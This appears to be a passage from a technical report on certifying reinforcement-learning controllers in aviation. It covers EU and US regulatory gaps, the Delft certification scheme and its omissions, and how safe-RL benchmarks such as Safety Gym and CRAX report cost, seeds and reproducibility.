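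Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products. The earlier date would probably apply to a learned controller that acts as a safety component of an electricity grid, and the later date to one inside a surgical robot. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* says the delay was meant to ensure that technical standards and support are in place before enforcement begins.

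The AI Act's requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through aviation law, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA cites this link as background to its first rule proposal. RL could therefore fall under the AI Act but be missing from the aviation specifications meant to implement it.

### How the gap blocks an applicant

Suppose a company trains a policy to land a cargo drone in gusty wind and wants approval in both Europe and the United States. If the software were conventional, the company could follow DO-178C and know roughly what each authority would ask for. Because it uses RL, the company has to devise a means of compliance, persuade both authorities to accept it, and pay for any tests they add. If an authority rejects the simulator late in the project, the company may have to retrain the policy and start testing again.

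The company also can't consult a record of what earlier applicants had to prove. It might propose 3,000 simulated landings when the assessor wants 300,000, or real landings, or a second simulator. The assessor has no agreed figure either and is likely to be cautious, because approving an unsafe drone would be far worse for the authority than delaying a safe one.

The hardest problem is that authorities want evidence from service before they trust a new technique, but a system cannot enter service without approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues name limited operating experience as one reason EASA will not yet consider machine learning for the most critical functions.

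The company could run the policy in shadow mode on drones that a conventional controller flies. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 provides for such "shadow operations" as a way to gather service experience. How much they help depends on the required failure rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous commands occur less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without one. A fleet of 50 drones, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need about three years to do this. For a limit of once in 10 million hours, the same fleet would need about 300 years. Even then, shadow mode would provide little evidence about the policy's long-term behaviour.

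The FAA suggests gaining early experience where mistakes do less harm, such as in experimental aircraft, uncrewed aircraft and cargo flights, before moving to more critical uses. This would suit the drone company, but its record would be weak evidence about an airliner, which has different dynamics and a much lower tolerance for failure.

EASA's draft also proposes some credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one, except where failure would be catastrophic, and never below a set floor. This could bring a level B system within EASA's initial limit, if EASA let the reduced level count towards that limit. But the applicant would need convincing evidence of the benefit, and for an RL policy most of that evidence would come from a simulator.

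A company can avoid part of the problem by using RL only as a design tool. EASA suggests in its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. For example, RL could search for good values of the two gains in InnoCube's conventional controller. Engineers would then check the resulting formula by ordinary methods, and no neural network would run on board. But a two-gain formula can't represent most of what a network can learn.

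### Whether any authority has approved a learned policy

There is no well-documented case of an aviation authority certifying a policy trained with RL for a safety-critical function. The Collins network is the closest precedent, but the available account doesn't describe it as RL, and the pilot can ignore its advice. InnoCube's policy has controlled a real spacecraft, which is useful engineering evidence. It isn't a regulatory precedent, because aircraft certification rules don't apply to satellites and a failed experiment would have endangered little except the satellite.

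The first approval will probably be for a fixed policy with a narrow operational design domain, a low assurance level, and a monitor of the kind ASTM F3269 describes, which can switch to a conventional backup. The authority could then rely mainly on the monitor and backup. Such an approval would show that a system containing an RL policy can be safe, but not how to certify a policy without a backup.

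### Would general safety standards be enough?

RL may not need its own standard. Aviation regulations set limits on the effects of failure, regardless of how designers produced the controller. The FAA's first principle is to work within the existing system and add new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient. The Collins approval shows that this approach can work for a neural network. A separate standard for every training technique would also become outdated, because developers often combine techniques, for example by training a policy on recorded examples and then improving it with RL.

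The UK Civil Aviation Authority's consultation document *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* states that two general safety paragraphs for small aeroplanes do not provide adequate specifications for machine learning. The industry committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 also concluded that traditional development methods could not provide enough confidence on their own. General standards can set the acceptable risk, but an applicant also needs to know what evidence would show that a reward function or a simulator is good enough.

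A stronger objection is that a standard written now would lock in immature methods. RL research moves faster than standards committees, so a technique could be out of date by the time the standard is published. A standard might, for instance, have required developers to randomise a simulator over the whole plausible range of its parameters, a seemingly prudent method that barely helped in Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment. Once a method is in a standard, companies have a reason to keep using it even when a better one exists, because the assessor already accepts it.

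This is a good argument against prescribing algorithms, but a much weaker one against prescribing evidence. A standard could require an applicant to state the safety constraint, compare the simulator with real measurements and report every version of the policy that went through the approval tests, whatever algorithm produced it. Waiting also means that each applicant must negotiate privately, and the resulting agreements may become a standard that nobody outside those negotiations has had a chance to criticise.

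## A proposed certification scheme for reinforcement learning in aviation

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, proposes requirements written specifically for RL and lists the evidence an applicant would have to present. The scheme has no official status.

### Four levels

An applicant first places the application in one of four levels, based on the severity of the worst foreseeable outcome and how much authority the policy has, ranging from advising a person to acting alone. The severity categories follow a safety manual from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

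| Level | Worst foreseeable outcome |
|---|---|
| A, catastrophic | Safe operation cannot continue, and many people could die |
| B, hazardous | Safe operation cannot continue, and people could die |
| C, major | Operations become less efficient, or a few people suffer injuries |
| D, minor | Safety margins shrink, but a human operator can cover the loss |

Authority matters because a person who reviews each decision may catch a mistake, but the level of authority can be hard to judge. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' overview of RL in aviation rates both attitude control and "Autonomous Air Traffic Control" as non-autonomous. An applicant in doubt must choose the higher level.

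The requirements are cumulative, so a Level A applicant must also meet those for Levels B, C and D. A riskier system needs more evidence, and the applicant can't replace simple demonstrations with a sophisticated analysis. A company could certify a low-risk version first and add to that evidence later.

### The six areas

The requirements cover six areas. In this scheme, "agent" means the aircraft or other equipment that carries out the policy's actions, not the program that learns.

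| Area | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Use cases show that the policy makes successful decisions in expected situations | Full analysis of every state and action, or, for a neural network, use only in tested combinations |
| Environment | The applicant declares that training used a "fair representation" of the real environment | Training takes place in a safe real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and tests cover all ranges of uncertainty and disturbance |
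| Agent | The applicant declares that the training agent fairly represents the real one | Training uses real data from the agent, and safeguards limit the policy's control if the agent performs unexpectedly |
| Actions | A list of actions in the most common states shows that none is illegal | Analysis of actions and sequences shows no illegal action or temporary "bad" state, and safeguards and contingency plans are in place |
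| Hazards | The applicant declares that the policy is robust and that tests covered a fair number of cases | Tests cover all operations and worst cases, and safeguards predict hazards and untested states |
| Updates | The applicant declares that the update will not hinder existing functions | Any change requires a new certification |

At Level D, four of the six areas require only a declaration. Level C requires evidence in those four areas instead, and Level B adds safeguards against rare events and unexpected behaviour by the agent.

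The agent has its own requirements because a policy learns the limits of the equipment it trained with. If the simulated aircraft could climb at 2,000 feet a minute but a heavily loaded real one can climb at only 1,200, an instruction that worked in training might come too late. The applicant must also examine communication delays and describe how the agent will interact with other agents nearby.

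A temporary "bad" state is a dangerous situation that a policy enters because the expected later outcome is good. For example, a policy might let two aircraft converge for a minute to avoid delaying both. Levels A and B prohibit such states. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts exploration and may produce a less effective policy.

The applicant must submit the usual documents for aviation software, such as plans, source code, test results and problem reports, together with some that are specific to RL:

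- the policy files, which may include the network's structure and weights, the training settings and stored experience;
- the simulator's software, with an analysis of the simulated environment and agents;
- an analysis of how long the policy takes to respond to a new state.

The list does not mention rejected policies, so an assessor might not learn how many versions the developer tried.

### Tabular and neural-network methods

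The algorithm requirements depend on how a policy stores what it has learned. Tabular methods, such as basic Q-learning, store a separate value for each state-action pair, so an engineer can read the table to see what the policy will do in every state. Approximate methods, such as deep Q-learning, use a neural network to estimate these values. They can handle far more states, including continuous ones, but nobody can list what the policy will do in every state.

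At Levels D and C, applicants present use cases, whether their policy is tabular or a neural network. At Levels B and A, an applicant with a tabular policy must analyse every state and action. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this impossible for a neural network, so they allow the network to operate only in state and action combinations that the applicant has tested. Because neural networks are less transparent, they would accept one only where the task requires it.

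A complete table shows what a policy will do, but not why or whether it is right. An engineer could read a table with a few hundred entries, but checking millions of entries against a safety rule requires a program.

The two categories can also overlap. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) combines neural networks with a table in a simplified system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The system's vertical version starts from a table of the best advice for about 36 million situations, computed by solving a Markov decision process with a known model rather than by trial and error. The team trained nine small networks to reproduce this table, ran them on every entry, and stored the entries they got wrong, about 2 per cent, in a smaller table.

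In service, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest listed one and looks that up in the smaller table. If it isn't there, the system uses the network's answer. Because the team has tested every listed situation, this design could meet the scheme's rule for neural networks and arguably its rule for tables.

The guarantee covers only the listed situations. In the horizontal version, the listed times to closest approach include 40 and 60 seconds but nothing in between, so the system treats an encounter 49 seconds away as 40 seconds away. Christensen and colleagues guarantee that the advice matches the table, but it may not be the best advice for the actual encounter. A full-scale horizontal system would also need roughly 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

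### Two applications

*Condition-Based Maintenance scheduling of an aircraft fleet under partial observability* (Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) describes a planning aid that could serve as a test case for this scheme. For each free maintenance slot in a fleet of 34 aircraft, a neural network chooses one of the ten most urgent aircraft, the aircraft already booked, or none. In a comparison based on 1,517 real tasks from a European airline, neither the network nor the airline let any task become overdue. The network made 22 late changes to the schedule, and the airline made 43.

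Level D seems appropriate if a human planner approves every schedule and a separate system flags overdue tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues rate the criticality of maintenance applications anywhere from low to high, so the applicant would have to show that a mistake could not leave a critical part unchecked.

The other case is a hypothetical system that keeps aircraft apart by issuing instructions to turn or change altitude without a controller's approval. It belongs in Level A because a collision could kill hundreds of people. The table lists what each applicant might have to provide.

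| Area | Maintenance adviser, Level D | Separation system, Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Example schedules with every task on time | A record of tested encounters, and a way to keep the policy within them |
| Environment | A declaration that the training data represent the airline's workload | Evidence that the simulator closely matches real airspace, including wind, position errors and lost messages |
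| Agent | A declaration that the simulated hangar and staff resemble the real ones | Real performance data for every type of aircraft it may instruct, and a monitor for slow responses |
| Actions | Common situations in which it never books a slot without enough staff | Analysis of single instructions and whole sequences, and a plan for handing over control |
| Hazards | A declaration that tests covered a fair number of cases | Worst-case tests, such as a storm that diverts many aircraft at once, and a detector for untested situations |
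| Updates | A declaration that existing functions will still work | A new certification |

The maintenance applicant could easily justify using a neural network. The network has 134 inputs, and even if each could take only two values, a lookup table would need about 2 × 10⁴⁰ rows. Response time would not be a problem, since planning each day took about six seconds on a laptop.

Other requirements would be harder to interpret. The applicant must list the policy's actions in "the most common states", but each state consists of 134 values, which will rarely all be the same on two planning days. Tseremoglou and Santos trained the network on ten days of airline data. The applicant could declare these data representative of the airline's work, although ten days cannot include both summer and winter.

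The separation system might belong in a lower level if it only made recommendations to a controller, like the agent in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. Because of automation bias, the applicant would need evidence that controllers catch the system's mistakes.

### Terms without measures

The separation applicant would not know how closely the simulator must match the real environment, because the scheme provides no measure of similarity or fidelity. The simulator must have "a good degree of similarity" to the real environment at Level C, be "similar" at Level B and have "a high level of fidelity" at Level A, but it isn't obvious that "similar" is stricter than "a good degree of similarity". One assessor might accept a simulator that predicts an aircraft's position to within 500 metres after a minute, while another might insist on 50 metres. By contrast,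 the delivery vehicle in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* had numerical limits, so its assessors could show that it failed.

A later document could supply the figures. Until then, these terms give an applicant little more guidance than authorities' existing general safety rules.

The scheme also leaves out acceptable failure rates. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, explain that aviation safety engineers normally rate the severity of each way a system could fail and set its maximum probability per flight hour accordingly. Their example is a system that identifies lights connected to an aircraft's electronics. Assigning the wrong colour to a light has no effect on safety, but treating another device as a light could start a fire.

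Ribeiro and colleagues use the severity categories without the maximum probabilities. The applicant must declare how well it understands the probability of each hazard, but no level limits that probability. A separation system could therefore meet the written requirements whether its developers expected one collision in a million flights or one in a billion.

### What counts as a tested combination

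Most neural-network policies accept continuous inputs without rounding them, so an aircraft 5.01 nautical miles away is in a different state from one 5.02 nautical miles away. Read literally, the rule would almost never let such a policy act, because the policy would hardly ever encounter exactly the same state twice.

The applicant could divide each state variable into ranges, as with ODD coverage, and test one example from every combination of ranges. Suppose five variables describe each nearby aircraft and each variable has ten ranges. One nearby aircraft gives 100,000 combinations, two give 10 billion and three give 10¹⁵. At a million simulated encounters a second, testing every combination for three aircraft once would take about 32 years. One test per combination would also reveal little about the other states within it.

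Formal verification can cover a whole range of states at once. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier collision-avoidance study that divided a reduced set of situations into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. The study used a program to try to prove, for each box, that the network's advice agreed with the original table throughout. Where the proof failed, the system used the table instead. This method gives "tested" a precise meaning for continuous states, but the study covered only fixed aircraft speeds and a single time to closest approach.

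### Requirements that conflict

Some of the scheme's rules contradict each other. The algorithm rules exempt neural networks from a full analysis of states and actions, but the Level B environment rules require that analysis with no exemption. Because Level A includes Level B's requirements, no neural network could strictly qualify for either level.

Because each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it, the scheme also creates a conflict for systems trained in the real world. Level A allows training in a safe real environment, but Levels B and C require a simulated one. A policy trained only on real flights would therefore meet the Level A rule but fail the rules for Levels B and C. Both conflicts are presumably oversights, and a revised version could fix each with one sentence.

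### No requirement on the reward

Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a policy learns by maximising reward, but none of the requirements in the six areas concerns the reward function, and the document list doesn't mention it. An assessor might find the formula in the simulator's code, but the applicant would not have to explain it or show that it gives a safe flight a higher reward than a crash.

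An assessor could miss problems with the maintenance adviser's reward weights. Tseremoglou and Santos set them by trial and error, and the weight for overdue tasks is five times the weight for schedule changes. An assessor should ask whether this ratio is right, and whether it should be the same for an overdue task on a cabin light as for one on a brake.

Rewards also change during development. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes changing the reward function by adding components, adjusting their weights or rescaling them, and reports the results for each iteration. Under the Delft scheme, an applicant could submit only the final policy and leave out this history.

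Use cases would expose a policy that had learned to crash, but probably not a reward that gave too little weight to a rare emergency. The lack of a reward requirement is the scheme's most serious omission, but also one of the easiest to fix, by adding the reward requirements outlined earlier as a seventh area.

### Recertification after a change

Under the scheme, retraining a Level B policy requires a new certification. A developer may certify additional training separately if it extends the policy to new situations and demonstrably leaves existing behaviour unchanged. At Level A, every change to the model requires a new certification.

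Ribeiro and colleagues have good reason to be this strict, because retraining can change a neural network's behaviour in every state. The Level B exception is much easier to use with a table than with a network, because a program can compare the table's old and new entries one by one.

The Level A rule could nevertheless make a system less safe. Suppose engineers discover that the separation policy reacts slowly in strong crosswinds, and recertifying a corrected version would take a year. Until then, the operator must either withdraw the system or keep using a policy with a known fault. A company might also avoid looking for minor faults if correcting any of them required expensive recertification. Luettig and colleagues argue that certification needs to support the continuous evolution of AI.

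A better rule would require repeating every test that the change could affect and keep the rest of the evidence. For instance, the hazard analysis and the simulator's validation may still apply after retraining. When the number of states is finite, even a complete check can be quick. The vertical collision-avoidance system takes about 46 microseconds to produce an answer on an ordinary processor, so running it on all 36 million entries would take about half an hour.

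The rule is probably too lenient at Level D. A developer could change the reward, retrain the whole policy and merely declare that existing functions will still work. Rerunning the original use cases would take little effort and provide actual evidence.

### The scheme's limits and its rivals

Ribeiro and colleagues describe the scheme as an initial framework, not a complete solution. They plan to apply it next to RL systems in the final stage of development, to find out which requirements are hard to meet and which properties are missing. They also want to add benchmarks for simulators and work with regulators. There appears to be no published trial of the scheme on a real system, and no detailed critique of it.

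HUCAN, an EU-funded research project, has made a wider proposal that is not specific to RL. ATC Network's *HUCAN proposes new approach to certifying AI in air traffic management* reports that the proposal covers advanced automation both in aircraft and on the ground.

Sherifi proposes a different approach for deep RL in aerospace, based on the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. Instead of meeting a fixed list of requirements, the applicant argues that the system has three properties:

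- intent: the specified behaviour is what people actually want;
- correctness: the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions;
- innocuity: anything in the system that the specification doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

Sherifi also lists four checks from a 2021 aerospace paper. One requires the total reward in the real environment to be within a set margin of the total in training. An assessor could measure this, unlike "a good degree of similarity". But if the reward function is wrong, a policy can earn the same high total in both environments and still be unsafe.

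Under the intent property, an applicant would have to argue that the specified behaviour is the right one, which covers part of what the Delft scheme omits. Luettig and colleagues applied both the Overarching Properties and EASA's guidance to their light-identification system, which does not use RL. Many of EASA's objectives did not apply because they concern human users, whereas the Overarching Properties helped the team find weaknesses in their safety argument. However, each applicant using the Overarching Properties constructs a different argument, which makes applications hard to compare. An authority could reduce this problem by requiring every argument to address the six Delft areas and the reward.

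## Benchmarks, reporting and reproducibility

An assessor who needs a figure for a term such as "robust" might look in published research, where researchers compare RL methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with common scoring rules. Before relying on a benchmark result, the assessor should ask whether someone can rerun the original code and get the same numbers, whether another team can write its own code and reach the same conclusion, and whether the comparison between methods was fair.

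Rerunning the code is the easiest test to pass and shows the least, because a program with a mistake in its cost function produces the same wrong number every time. A second team that writes its own program may expose the mistake. But both teams could still be wrong about which method is better, for example if both ran the rival method with poor settings.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Much of the field's measurement practice comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments in which a robot goes to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes its 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. Each step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or hitting a fragile vase,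 and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random before every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's average return, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. Their experiments used a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost of a training episode was exactly at the limit.

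*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) extended the suite with more robots and tasks, including speed limits. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) uses the video game *Doom*, where the agent sees only a first-person view. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt robot tasks like those in Safety-Gymnasium to run on graphics processors and added new tasks.

| Suite | Tasks | Examples of what adds cost | Budget | Seeds in its own tests |
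|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (2019) | 18 environments for three robots | Entering a hazard zone, pressing the wrong button | 25 per episode | 3 |
| HASARD (2025) | Six game tasks at three levels | Harming bystanders, falling, standing on lava | Set for each task | 5 |
| CRAX (2026) | Eight robot tasks at three levels | Collisions, speeding, leaving the permitted area | 25 per episode | 10 |

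### What the newer suites found

Both newer suites tested PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that ignores cost, against several methods designed to keep cost within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds the adjustable penalty described earlier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this penalty overshoots because it responds only to the accumulated excess cost. The penalty in PPO-PID also responds to the current excess and to how fast cost is changing. P3O raises its penalty whenever the policy breaks the limit, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy.

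PPO-PID was arguably the best method on HASARD. It consistently met the cost limits and usually earned more reward than its rivals. P3O often earned more reward but exceeded the limit in several environments. On the easiest level of a weapon-carrying task, plain PPO earned a reward of 9.68 with a cost of 109, while PPO-PID earned 8.99 with a cost of 50.

The methods ranked differently on CRAX. Across its 24 combinations of task and level, P3O had the highest reward within budget in eight, FOCOPS in six and PPO-PID in only one. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within budget in 23 but had the highest reward in just two. The suites differ in tasks, sensors and software, so the two results are compatible, but a paper that tested on only one suite could mislead readers about which method is best.

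Some CRAX scores depend on tiny differences in cost. On the easiest version of a task in which a small robot travels between goals, FOCOPS had the highest reward of the constrained methods, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 disqualified it. PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. In a shorter run with the same settings and three seeds, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have ranked first. On two other tasks at that level, even plain PPO stayed within the cost limit, so a "safe" result there does not show whether a method can respect a constraint.

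### Two methods that change places

In another CRAX task, a simulated humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit. At the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian ranks first by final cost, with an average of 12.0 compared with 14.3 for PPO-PID, but PPO-PID ranks first by total violation because it exceeded the budget by less during training.

The table uses invented figures to show how this can happen. It gives the average cost per episode for two methods in each fifth of training, with a budget of 25.

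| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 150 | 80 |
| Second fifth | 60 | 30 |
| Third fifth | 20 | 18 |
| Fourth fifth | 15 | 15 |
| Last fifth | **12** | 14 |
| Average excess over 25 | 32 | **12** |
| Average cost | 51.4 | **31.4** |

The excess counts only the amount above the budget, so for method X it is (125 + 35 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 32. CRAX reports this figure as a fraction of the budget, which gives 1.28 for X and 0.48 for Y.

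If all training happens in a simulator, final cost matters more and X may be better. If a real robot learns among people, Y is better, because X causes far more harm before it improves.

The ranking of two methods can also depend on whether training cost is measured as the average over all episodes or as the amount above the budget. A method that costs 24 in every episode never exceeds the budget. One that costs 45 per episode in the first fifth of training and 10 afterwards exceeds it at first, but has a lower average cost, 17. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, arguing that equal sums usually mean equal risk. Reporting both measures would add one line to a table.

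### Budgets, averages and robots that stand still

Two papers can report "safe" results on the same tasks with different cost limits. The Safety Gym and CRAX papers use a limit of 25, while Rao and colleagues used zero in tests of their method. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a protocol for learning from recorded data. On one group of tasks, the protocol tests each method at limits of 20, 40 and 80 and averages the scores. If a method had costs of 28, 32 and 56, its average cost would be below the average limit, even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 40 per cent.

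Using the same cost budget for every task doesn't solve the problem. When *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* applied a budget of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, every method's return fell to near zero on two of them, which made the methods impossible to tell apart. Reporting return and cost separately at several budgets is fairer.

An average cost also hides rare disasters, as policies A and B showed earlier. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows the usual practice of calling a policy safe if its average cost is within budget, but notes that such a policy may still violate the constraint in some states. The paper used three training runs and tested each on 20 episodes. A policy that has a serious accident in one episode in 100 has an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 episodes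 without one. Rao and colleagues tested each of their policies 300 times, which is just enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent if no test fails.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports each method's average cost, along with how often and by how much it exceeded the limit during training. Some researchers also count catastrophes, meaning episodes whose cost is more than four times the budget.

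A low cost can also mean that the robot is doing very little. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, ran 1,000 test episodes of a simulated race-car task, and no car completed the first of the seven stages. The methods with lower costs had mostly just driven less far. Safety scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of task completion.

### Seeds

Training starts from random network weights and includes random exploration. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating a run with a different seed shows how much the result depends on them.

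*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the two best-known studies of how much reinforcement learning results vary between runs. In 2018, Henderson and others changed only the random seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and others showed that comparing average scores from five runs per task on a set of Atari games would find a nonexistent improvement more than half the time. When they took the uncertainty into account, several widely cited advances disappeared or reversed. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the runs. The interquartile mean is good for comparing typical performance but is a poor summary of safety, because the worst quarter may contain the accidents.

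CRAX is fast enough for researchers to measure the effect of seeds directly. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on each of the eight easiest tasks. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent either side of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30 per cent at 20 seeds, because training sometimes failed altogether.

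The interval can be misleading with few seeds. On two tasks, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The original Safety Gym experiments used three seeds, which is too few to distinguish methods of similar quality.

### Tuning and implementation

Researchers naturally spend more time choosing settings for their own RL method than for its rivals. In one CRAX task, a robot has to push a block to a goal. With the settings used in the main comparison, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 25 and FOCOPS earned 50. Lowering the setting that limits how much PPO changes the policy at each update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward to 81, while its cost stayed close to 25. FOCOPS would therefore rank first in a paper that used 0.3 but probably last in one that used 0.1.

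The penalty's starting value and adjustment speed also affect results. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports that a high starting penalty makes exploration safer but may stop the agent from completing the task, and that a penalty that adjusts too quickly will oscillate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), the Lagrangian baseline earned 0.607 on a large map with one adjustment speed and nothing with a speed 15 times higher. The paper includes these trials and explains how the final settings were chosen, so readers can check whether the baseline was tuned fairly.

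Results also depend on the simulator. Tomilin and colleagues compared a four-legged robot in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, using the same speed limit, cost budget and type of algorithm. Both versions reached a reward of about 3,000 with costs near 25, but the CRAX robot took about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million and exceeded the budget by less during training. The two simulators calculate contact forces differently and limit the robot's commands at different points. The comparison suggests that the method behaves broadly the same in both, but a paper that compared one method's training violations in CRAX with another's in Safety-Gymnasium would also be comparing the simulators.

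### When results are repeated

Ray and colleagues found that constrained policy optimisation was much worse than Lagrangian methods at staying within budget on Safety Gym, the opposite of the original 2017 result. Their team included the lead author of the 2017 work. The table gives average scores over the 18 environments as percentages of unconstrained PPO's scores.

| Method | Return | Excess cost of the final policy | Cost rate in training |
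|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

The researchers suspected that approximation errors mattered more in these harder environments. They had also left out the original method's learned failure predictor, so this was not an exact replication. Their results still show that findings from a few tasks may not carry over to others.

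A more recent example is one team's two papers on the same method. In their June paper, *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added an image-recognition model to PPO-Lagrangian to score how closely each camera frame matched descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They reported that this warned of collisions in advance and reduced catastrophes in a driving simulator at medium difficulty. Their September paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested the method again.

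| Driving difficulty | Catastrophe rate, June | Catastrophe rate, September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No improvement | Rose from 14.0% to 32.7% |
| Medium | Fell from 41% to 26% | 26.0% to 28.0%, no detectable change |
| Hard | No improvement | Fell from 31.6% to 19.4% |

The September paper explains several of the weaknesses. Two sets of policies trained with the same configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points in catastrophe rate, more than half the improvement at the hard level. The simulator also drew every test scenario from the training pool, although the June paper described its tests as held out.

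The claim of advance warning also failed. In the race-car task, the image scores were lower on average before a collision, and the term meant to tighten the penalty early had almost no effect on it. The June paper also reported a return of 31.8 for the method in that task, compared with 0.7 for plain PPO-Lagrangian, but nearly all of it was a bonus that the method added to its own reward during training, and the return without the bonus was 0.06.

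The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion. In the race-car task, the new method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for a closely matched version of PPO-Lagrangian and 18.3 per cent for a version with different settings. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that this comparison provides no evidence about safety. They published the details, but the comparison was not an independent replication, and another team could get different results.

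### What a certifier can use

Suppose the developer of a delivery robot cites a paper that reports an average cost of 20 for the robot's training method, against a budget of 25. Without the result for each seed, the assessor can't tell whether all ten training runs had a cost of about 20 or nine had a cost of 15 and the tenth had a cost of 65. Without the distribution of costs, the assessor can't estimate how often a serious violation occurs. If the paper also omits the software versions, the assessor can't rerun the same experiment to find out.

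Conference rules don't guarantee this information. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Under the checklist, papers should provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results, but authors don't have to release their code. That may be adequate for a research paper, whose readers can wait for other teams to test the idea, but an assessor has to make a decision about a particular robot.

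Even a perfectly reported benchmark score would not be evidence that a robot is safe. The score is an average over several policies trained with the same method, whereas the developer will install one policy. The benchmark's hazards, sensors and cost budget also need not match the robot's, and a cost of 25 in Safety Gym cannot be converted into injuries per hour. Ray and colleagues say that their Safety Gym environments are inspired by practical safety problems but do not simulate them exactly.

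Benchmarks can still help a developer choose a training method earlier in development, or show that a new implementation of a known method works as expected. The safety case then needs tests of the installed policy under the conditions declared for that policy.

### A minimum reporting list

A paper or application that reports safe RL results should include at least:

- the versions of the task, simulator, algorithm code and libraries, with any changes to them;
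- the cost function, budget, episode length and discount factor;
- the number of seeds and the result for each one, including failed runs;
- the number of test episodes per policy, and whether the test scenarios were separate from those used in training;
- the share of episodes over budget, the share far over it and the worst episode, as well as the average;
- the total cost and the total excess over the budget during training;
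- task completion, and the return without any bonus that the method adds;
- the settings tried for every method, including the baselines, and the rule for choosing among them.

Most of this information already exists in the training logs that a safety case needs, so recording it takes little extra work. Running extra seeds takes more computing time. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor, but would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. A small laboratory with a slow simulator could reasonably run fewer seeds if it reports wider intervals and makes weaker claims.

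### The risk of overfitting

One objection to standard benchmarks is that researchers will develop methods that suit the benchmark and little else. This can happen even when researchers are honest. If 20 equally good methods are each measured with a typical error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. If everyone then builds on the top-scoring method, they will have chosen it by luck. Safety Gym's random layouts stop an agent from memorising one map, but researchers can still tune their methods to that type of map.

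Changing the tasks regularly would reduce overfitting but make new results hard to compare with old ones. A benchmark could instead have a fixed public part for comparing methods over time and a hidden part that an independent group runs and replaces each year. A large gap between a method's public and hidden scores would suggest overfitting. The secret verification plan for the simulated delivery vehicle worked similarly.
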